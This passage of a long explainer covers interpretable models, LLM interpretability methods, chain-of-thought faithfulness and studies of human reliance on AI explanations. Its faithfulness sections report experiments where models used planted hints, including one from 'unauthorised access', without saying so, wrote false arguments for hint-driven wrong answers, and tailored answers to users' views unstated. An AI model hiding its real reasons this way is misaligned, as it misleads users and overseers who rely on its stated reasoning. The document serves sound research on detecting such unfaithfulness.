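| EBM, tuned | yes | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | no | 1,209 | 1,225 | 1,212 | 20.8% |
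| Linear model, tuned | yes | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

Going by its ratings, LightGBM, another black box made of many trees, should beat the EBM on 66% of datasets for classification (choosing a category, such as "will repay") and 89% of those for regression (predicting a number, such as a price). The EBM still does slightly better overall than XGBoost with default settings, which many organisations might otherwise use. The tuned entries combine several versions of each model, so a single EBM that a person could read would probably do a little worse. With default settings, the EBM's overall rating was 1,192.

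The top two rows are *tabular foundation models*. Their developers train a neural network in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A user then gives it the labelled rows of a new table, and it predicts the missing labels without further training. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that every method in TabArena's top ten was either a tabular foundation model or a highly optimised system that combines models automatically. Kumo-Tabular's rating implies that it should beat the EBM on about 98% of the datasets.

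However, a win can be narrow. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90 and the best method reduces its error by 20.6%, the average, that method reaches about 0.92. This overstates how far an EBM trails any particular rival, because the best method differs from one dataset to the next. Even so, Rudin was writing before these models existed, and the gap between EBMs and the best method is now wider than the gap between EBMs and tuned trees.

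Some researchers are trying to make the new models partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) turns each prediction into a weighted vote of past cases. On 55 yes-or-no tasks, its versions were right 82.8% to 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the original. The lender could show A which earlier applicants counted most. But a neural network scores how similar two applicants are, and A could not check the basis for those scores.

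### Where readable models fall short

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and speech, where the raw data are pixels or sound. A rule about one pixel means nothing to a reader. For images, Rudin points to *prototype networks*, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might call a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. The weighted similarities determine the answer, and these networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But as with the weighted vote, the similarities come from layers that nobody can read.

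Language models have no interpretable substitute, not even a partial one. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they write that large language models have no known interpretable form and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

It is harder to judge how well readable models perform on very large tables. Cheng and colleagues also report results for BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets, 27 of which have more than 100,000 rows. Linear models ranked near the bottom, but the comparison did not include an EBM. Billa and colleagues found that symbolic regression performed worse relative to other readable methods as the number of rows grew, probably because its bias toward short formulas kept it from using the extra detail.

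A model in a readable form can still be too big to read. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, which a doctor could go through in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict hospital readmissions from thousands of attributes. The resulting model was as accurate as the best black box they tried, but few people would look at thousands of graphs.

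Rudin answers that a long model can still give each person a short, exact reason. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "a recent missed payment and a high share of late accounts". Any condition that a refused applicant meets fully justifies the refusal, so the applicant needs to see only one. As in B's case, though, fixing that problem may not be enough for approval. An approval also has no short reason, because the applicant must meet none of the conditions.

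### Choosing by task

A readable model is a reasonable default for yes-or-no decisions based on a few dozen meaningful columns, as most lending and reoffending decisions are. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and small trees, moving on to GAMs, and measuring the gain at each step. A lender that finds a gap of 0.02 in AUC can estimate how many bad loans the more accurate model would avoid and weigh that against refusing people for reasons its staff cannot check. The readable model may take more work. Billa and colleagues found that an algorithm that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree algorithm.

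The case for a black box is stronger when the task is to predict a number, because black boxes have a larger accuracy advantage on such tasks and some predictions, such as next week's electricity demand, can soon be checked. The choice is hardest when nobody can check a high-stakes numerical prediction in time, and neither the leaderboards nor Rudin's argument is enough to decide it. With photographs, recordings and free text, an organisation can use a black box, leave the task to people, or have people turn the material into a table first, as the radiologists did when they recorded "lung collapse" for the pneumonia model.

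## Explaining large language models from their internals and their own words

No model that people can readily understand can replace a large language model, so people have to explain the large model itself. LIME and SHAP can score the words in a prompt, but these scores explain little about a long answer. Researchers therefore also use the activity inside the network and what the model writes about its own answers.

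### Why word scores explain little about a long answer

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the prompt and what it has written so far. A feature attribution explains one output, but each token is a separate output, so a long answer contains hundreds. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 400-token answer, measuring how much each earlier token contributed to each answer token requires 479,800 scores.

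An analyst can combine the attributions for each token of an answer into a single list, because the logarithm of the answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. But that list explains the exact wording, and a reader usually wants to know why the answer makes a certain claim, which the model could have worded in many other ways. Much of the credit also goes to words the model wrote itself. If it has written "We refused the loan because of your high", the next word is probably "debt", whatever the reason for the refusal.

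Word scores also miss any step that the text doesn't mention. Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". An attribution can score "capital" and "Dallas" but not "Texas", which isn't in the prompt. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to find out whether it used Texas.

### Finding features inside the network

Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons are poor units for human understanding because many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. A concept's direction identifies it when it is present alone, but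 when two are present at once, each reads at half its true strength, so the scheme works well only when few concepts occur together.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the internal activity x at one place in the network, for every token.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers, f = max(0, W_e·x + b_e). Each number is the strength of one *feature*.
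3. A decoder rebuilds the activity as x̂ = W_d·f + b_d, so each feature adds a fixed pattern in proportion to its strength.
4. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i.

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activity, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and name it, for example "legal language". A larger λ leaves fewer active features to read but makes the copy less accurate, the same trade-off that limits the size of a surrogate tree.

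In 2023 the method turned 512 neurons of a small language model into more than 4,000 features. According to Anthropic, a larger set of features gives a finer view of the model. The features available for an explanation therefore depend partly on how many the researchers choose to extract. Anthropic researchers later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features.

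A feature's label may be wrong if it is based only on example passages, so researchers also test the label by switching the feature on and off. When researchers held a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet far above its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Such tests matter because sparse autoencoders can produce features that appear interpretable on the usual summary measures even when trained on networks with random weights.

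### From features to a circuit

A *circuit* is a set of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another commercial model, as follows:

1. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a *transcoder*, to predict what each layer of neurons sends out from what it receives. Putting the transcoder in place of the neurons gives a *replacement model* made of features.
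2. They ran a prompt through both models and added a correction wherever the replacement differed, so that the two gave the same output on that prompt.
3. They calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection.
4. They dropped the features that hardly affected the answer and grouped the rest by hand under names such as "Texas".

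On the prompt about Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital city. Together these raised the probability of "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" also raised it, so the model combined a two-step route with a memorised shortcut.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it also held for the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features recorded on another prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Inserting Georgia features instead changed it to "Atlanta". This is strong evidence that the original model represents the state as a separate step, which a ranking of the prompt's words could not have shown.

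But the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered a small part of the model's activity. Without the corrections, the replacement produced the same most likely next token as the original in only about half of the cases tested. The corrections make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret them. The team also held fixed the network's *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens each token draws on, so the diagram doesn't show why the model drew on "Dallas".

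The replacement model is thus a surrogate. Its circuits are local explanations, much like a LIME explanation for one applicant, so a question about Chicago might depend more on the shortcut. Unlike LIME, the method produces claims about intermediate steps, and researchers can test each claim by changing the model's internals.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers may not need to train a replacement model to find a language model's circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of the model's own neurons are no larger than circuits made of learned features. They located small groups of neurons that carry out the step from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering them.

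In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the best-known example, a car detector in an image network whose signal seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. A second look showed that no later neuron used that combination, so the network was not storing the car there. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs began with one job and expanded from it. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

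Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a different model's neurons as interpretable. The new figures come from preliminary audits with better tools, and Cammarata says that they depend on what counts as one job.

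The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for one model, a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only some groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another AI could tell passages that activate it from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because few random texts will mention what a particular neuron responds to, such as Colorado.

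In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues simulated a neuron's activity from its description. They switched the neuron off and substituted the simulated values where its activity was strong, which undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. The description is therefore a fairly faithful surrogate for the neuron in the range where the neuron matters most.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the Gospels and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes "John" a more likely output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required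 altering many neurons, though most of them represented something related to that fact.

Neurons have some practical value too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do and help auditors find hidden behaviours, but usually detect harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

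Critics have questioned how far this makes a whole model readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to inspect those the largest model needs for a single token. inneratom-ai also found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested needs about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes a group that runs on every token.

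In another objection, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers turned to model internals partly to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's description may fit ordinary text well but fail on the unusual prompt that caused a problem, and tests on ordinary text can't show whether it does.

Reading a model's neurons directly removes one source of error, because it does not require training a replacement model that matches the original only half the time. But the explanation is still long. The counts from Gemma 3 are consistent with Suzuki and Wang's theorem that a completely faithful explanation of complex behaviour must be long. A small circuit may still be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether the model used the concept of Texas.

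### Reasons that sound right and reasons that are right

Asking a model for its reasons takes much less work than studying its internals. The reply may be *plausible*, meaning that a knowledgeable person would accept it, without being *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a loan officer gives a chatbot the three facts about applicant B, and it advises against lending because B's debt is too high. An experienced officer would find this reasonable. But if the chatbot actually followed the lender's formula, clearing the debt would not change its advice.

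Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a plausible explanation of how it added 36 and 59, but the explanation did not match the computation that Lindsey and colleagues traced inside the model. One group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, another determined that it ends in 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described a method taught in school that also gives 95, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

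Afroogh and colleagues call a model's accounts of its own reasoning *self-explanations*. There is no reason to expect these to be faithful by default, because a model learns from many texts in which people explain sums by carrying, and ordinary training does not compare its explanations with its internal activity.

*Chain-of-thought* reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer, has a better claim to be faithful. The model computes its answer partly from this text, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Researchers test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. On other tasks, a model may keep writing long after its answer is fixed. Reasoning that affects the answer can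 also leave out other influences on it.

### Planting a hint

To look for such omissions, researchers give a model information that could influence its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is A". In the cases where the model used the hint, they checked whether it mentioned doing so.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including one presented as coming from unauthorised access to a system, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training the model to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and programming problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on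 another.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic cautioned that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that models might be less able to leave out their real reasons on harder tasks.

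### Rates measured in 2026

Those rates are out of date, and newer ones vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model changed its answer to the one suggested, which happened 10,276 times. A language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer.

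The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model used for each token predicted very little of this rate. The table compares this judge with a second method, which first searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to three other language models. The table omits a sixth hint, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

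| Hint | Acknowledged, by the language-model judge | Acknowledged, by the keyword-first method |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint ranks second-lowest by one method and highest by the other. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while the judge assesses whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A companion paper by Young (2026) concludes that faithfulness measured in this way is not an objective property of a model. A model that changed its answer for an unrelated reason could also choose the suggested option by chance and be wrongly counted as unfaithful.

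Results from different years are hard to compare. DeepSeek R1's rate of acknowledging hints, for example, was 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the higher rate isn't evidence that models have become more faithful.

People who read only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. The prompt may account for some of the gap, since it asked the model to select one option and a short answer leaves little room for reasons.

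Hints in exam questions are artificial, but models used as assistants constantly receive information that might sway them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with public weights on 5,000 prompts that revealed a user's preference. In one example, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political leaning appears either in the message itself or in material that a software tool returns, such as emails. In either place, it is plainly summarized or the model has to infer it from raw text.

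Gema and colleagues asked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Their main measure is

share of all answers that follow the preference without saying so = share that follow it × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning includes the decision to follow it in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers follow the preference with no mention of that decision in the reasoning.

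All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when the user's message contained it. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw text. The raw texts were clear enough that each of the 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference more than 80% of the time.

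Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because more answers followed a preference in the user's message without saying so.

Gema and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning helps a reader spot tailored answers. GPT-5.6-Luna, another language model, read transcripts from eight models and reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. Adding the reasoning to the conversation and answer raised the AUC by no more than 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and gave no clear gain when the preference came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker reader, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. Some answers may have leaned towards the user's side anyway, so the study can't identify every hidden influence. But the results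 suggest that reasoning is least informative about material users are unlikely to have seen.

Like any simplified explanation, written reasons are short because they leave things out, and the reader can't tell from the text what is missing. A LIME explanation at least lists every fact it scored. Fluent text may also lead people to rely on it too much. As with B's lender, anyone who suspects that a particular input affected the output can test this by changing that input and running the model again.

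### Checking the words against the internals

Some researchers now use a model's internals to check its written reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that had read all of the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than that language model. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about the hint's influence, even when the written reasoning was a poor guide to it.

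Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the internal activity behind each token of the reasoning into words in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. A classifier then uses patterns in these translations to find where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The translation is itself a simplified explanation, so researchers have to test whether it is faithful too. Probes and classifiers learn from examples, so they work best on influences that researchers already know how to plant. Both may miss an influence that nobody suspected, just as heatmaps of ordinary X-rays failed to reveal the hospital tag.

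## Whether explanations help people rely on AI when they should

A loan officer who reads a faithful explanation of a score still has to decide whether to accept the score. Researchers study such decisions by giving people a task and an AI system's advice, showing explanations to only some of them, and counting their mistakes. They often find that explanations make people more likely to follow the advice, even when it is wrong.

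### Measuring reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by recording whether people take the AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and warn that high trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, since people may trust a system mainly because it agrees with them.

Trust still affects reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose 30 cases each with advice from a simulated AI, and to rate their trust in it after every case. The doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Raising trust therefore leads people to reject less correct advice but accept more wrong advice.

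An invented example shows how researchers count these mistakes. A loan officer judges 100 applications, then sees the model's advice on each and may change the decision. The officer's first decisions are right for 60 applications, and the model's advice is right for 70. Both are right for 45 and wrong for 15. Only the officer is right for another 15, and only the model is right for the remaining 25. The officer never changes a decision that the model agrees with.

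Four measures are in common use:

- The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the officer follows.
- The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that the officer rejects.
- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often the officer switches to the model's answer when only the model is right.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often the officer sticks to the original decision when only the officer is right.

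| What the officer does | Final decisions right | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees advice only, and switches in 10 of the 25 cases and 6 of the 15 | 64 | 70% | 21% | 40% | 60% |
| Also sees explanations, and switches in 20 of the 25 and 12 of the 15 | 68 | 90% | 7% | 80% | 20% |
| Always follows the model | 70 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Switches only when the model is right | 85 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

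In this example, the explanations raise the number of right decisions from 64 to 68, so a lender that measured only accuracy would call them a success. But the model contradicts 15 of the officer's right decisions, and the officer now abandons 12 of them instead of 6. The lender would get more decisions right by dropping the officer and always following the model. An officer is worth having only if they can tell the model's good advice from its bad advice, which could bring the total to 85.

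Even that ideal officer has an over-reliance rate of 50%, because the rate includes the 15 cases in which the officer and the model independently make the same mistake. RAIR and RSR exclude these cases. Calculating them requires people to make an initial decision before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review.

### The assumed path from explanation to trust

Many XAI papers assume that an explanation makes a model interpretable and that interpretability produces justified trust. Renftle and colleagues object that researchers assert these links without showing them. "Interpretability" has no agreed definition, so it is hard to test whether a method provides it or whether it leads to trust. Trust may not require interpretability, since people also trust technical systems because of their reputation and past performance.

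In a Vienna project, for example, residents worked with researchers on a tool that showed people their CO2 footprints. Atf and Lewis (2025) report in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* that users appreciated the detailed account of the calculations but trusted the tool mostly because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company.

Renftle and colleagues give the example of a woman whose spam filter has rejected an email. She might want to know how the filter separates spam from other email, why its verdict differs from her own, or what makes an email spam. They argue that XAI methods address only the first question, by replacing the filter's calculation with a simpler one in terms she understands. Her decision about whether to accept the verdict depends at least as much on the other two. Similarly, applicant A's SHAP values show how the lender's model arrived at 50,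 but the officer needs to know whether A would repay.

Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies of explainability and trust and found an average correlation of about 0.20, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies used questionnaires, so part of the correlation may come from people who like a system and rate everything about it highly. The correlation also doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

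### What explanations add to accuracy

Two well-known experiments from 2021 gave reasons to doubt that explanations help people judge when to rely on AI. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that letting people see how a simple, readable model worked did not help them catch its errors. This weakens Rudin's case for interpretable models, which is stronger if users notice the models' errors. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

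The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. They did better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 11 percentage points, explanations add about one point.

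Even this small gain is uncertain. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with the lowest. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar past cases did not differ reliably from one another. Haag also measured only accuracy, so an average near zero could hide a change like the loan officer's, in which people accept more advice, both good and bad.

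Explanations can affect confidence without affecting accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. The reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

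### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chatbot

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people benefit more from explanations when they can choose which ones to see. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications. For each application, they read 11 facts about the applicant, made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their decision. The advice was right 70% of the time.

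One group saw only the advice. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, a counterfactual and a what-if tool for changing the facts and running the model again. Three more groups got the same explanations through a chat. The first chat was scripted, the second was also scripted but referred back to the facts the participant had called most important, and the third ran on the language model GPT-4.

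| Interface | Final decisions right | Agreed with the AI | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat with references to the user's reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

All four interfaces with explanations made people much more likely to abandon a correct decision. Only the scripted chat reliably made them more likely to switch to correct advice, and the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Every group would have done better on average if it had always followed the AI. Participants spent an average of 62 minutes on the study with the GPT-4 chat, compared with 22 minutes with advice only.

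According to the paper's abstract, users gained a better understanding from the chat interface than from the dashboard, but the hypothesis test did not support this. When He and colleagues compared the facts people named as most important with the model's SHAP ranking, the GPT-4 group's choices matched it least well.

### Explanations that language models write for their answers

Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation,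 some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment, and the last two are calculated from them. The last column assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy, AI right half the time | Overall accuracy if the AI were right 90% of the time |
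|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Participants accepted most of the wrong answers even without an explanation. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the differences between conditions matter more than the acceptance rates themselves. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, whereas sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

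Explanations also made people less curious. When participants saw only a wrong answer, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

The last column shows why explanations can look harmless, or even helpful, when an AI is usually right. People accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, but the wrong ones are so few that the gain outweighs the harm. But if a lender or hospital employs a person to catch the AI's errors, how that person handles the few wrong answers matters most.

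Warren, Shklovski and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Show me the evidence* (2026). They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, and showed them an AI's verdict on each claim with its certainty as a percentage. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between two documents. Everyone could open the AI's two source documents in the same window.

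The type of explanation made no reliable difference. Across the three groups, people used 71% to 76% of the right verdicts and 32% to 39% of the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence made people more critical, which is plausible but untested, because all three groups had the evidence. People could also choose to do more research, which made it easy to decline a doubtful verdict without knowing the right answer.

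### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

One proposed cause of over-reliance is the effort of checking the AI's answer. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-rely less when explanations make checking easy. Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. For example, someone will probably check an email to their boss more carefully than an AI's judgement of whether a tweet sounds positive.

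The experiments with language models fit this account. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When participants did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question and were right more often when the AI was wrong (37% of the time, compared with 24%). Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they already were. In the fact-checking study, where participants could read the evidence without leaving the page, 64% opened both documents for every claim.

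An explanation can also lead people to check less because checking seems unnecessary. In the fact-checking study, 83% of the people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Opening fewer documents saved time and, in this case, did not make people noticeably more likely to use wrong verdicts.

A second proposed cause is that fluent text persuades people regardless of its content. Kim and colleagues suggest that readers may judge an answer by how well it reads or how expert it sounds. In their experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when it gave no explanation, which is a poor rule if wrong answers come with explanations too. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that plausible but unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's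 output.

He et al. attribute their results to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. The GPT-4 group fits this description, since it had the lowest RSR and the poorest grasp of which facts mattered to the model. However, participants' ratings of the explanations for clarity, coherence and usefulness did not differ reliably between interfaces. If GPT-4's fluency had made its explanations seem more convincing, those ratings should probably have shown it, so the illusion remains a conjecture.

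Effort and fluency are not the only obstacles, because many explanations contain nothing that would reveal an error even to a patient and sceptical reader. Suppose that A would repay the loan and that the lender's model is wrong to give so much weight to debt. A's SHAP values would be the same as if the model were right, because they describe the model's calculation whether or not it is mistaken. An officer who studied them would learn nothing about A's chances of repaying. The what-if tool in He and colleagues' dashboard has the same limitation. It could show applicant B what the lender would decide if B's debt or income changed, but an officer couldn't use it to check whether that decision would be right.

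An explanation exposes an error when it gives readers something to compare with what they already know. LIME's explanation exposed the wolf detector's reliance on snow because people know that snow is not part of a wolf. One of Theta's wrong answers also contained the evidence against it. The answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, from which a reader can work out that the share is roughly half.

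### Remedies that researchers have tested

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained contradictions of this kind. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI systems could highlight inconsistencies for the user. The evidence is limited because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

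The evidence that sources help is better, because Kim and colleagues assigned them at random. But the sources in their experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and the ones chatbots provide in everyday use may not be. Adding an explanation to the sources also reduced the benefit, and acceptance of wrong answers rose from 68.2% to 76.9%. A designer who wants people to check an AI's answer might therefore show the sources first and the explanation only on request, although the experiment did not test that order.

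Telling people how certain the AI is has had mixed results. Warren and colleagues' participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, so they paid attention to the number. Telling them in words why the AI was uncertain had no further effect on their reliance, and some found these explanations confusing. In Raees and Papangelis's summary of interventions, showing uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did feature attributions or similar past cases.

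The same summary lists second opinions and *cognitive forcing* among the methods that helped. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for example by making them commit to an answer first. Committing first is not enough on its own. In a study by He and colleagues, all participants made their own decision before seeing the advice, yet those who saw explanations still gave up most of the correct decisions that the AI contradicted.

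Srinivasan and Thomason adjusted the explanation to the user's trust. When trust was low, their simulated AI gave reasons for its advice, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why the advice might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Making people pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but pauses did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

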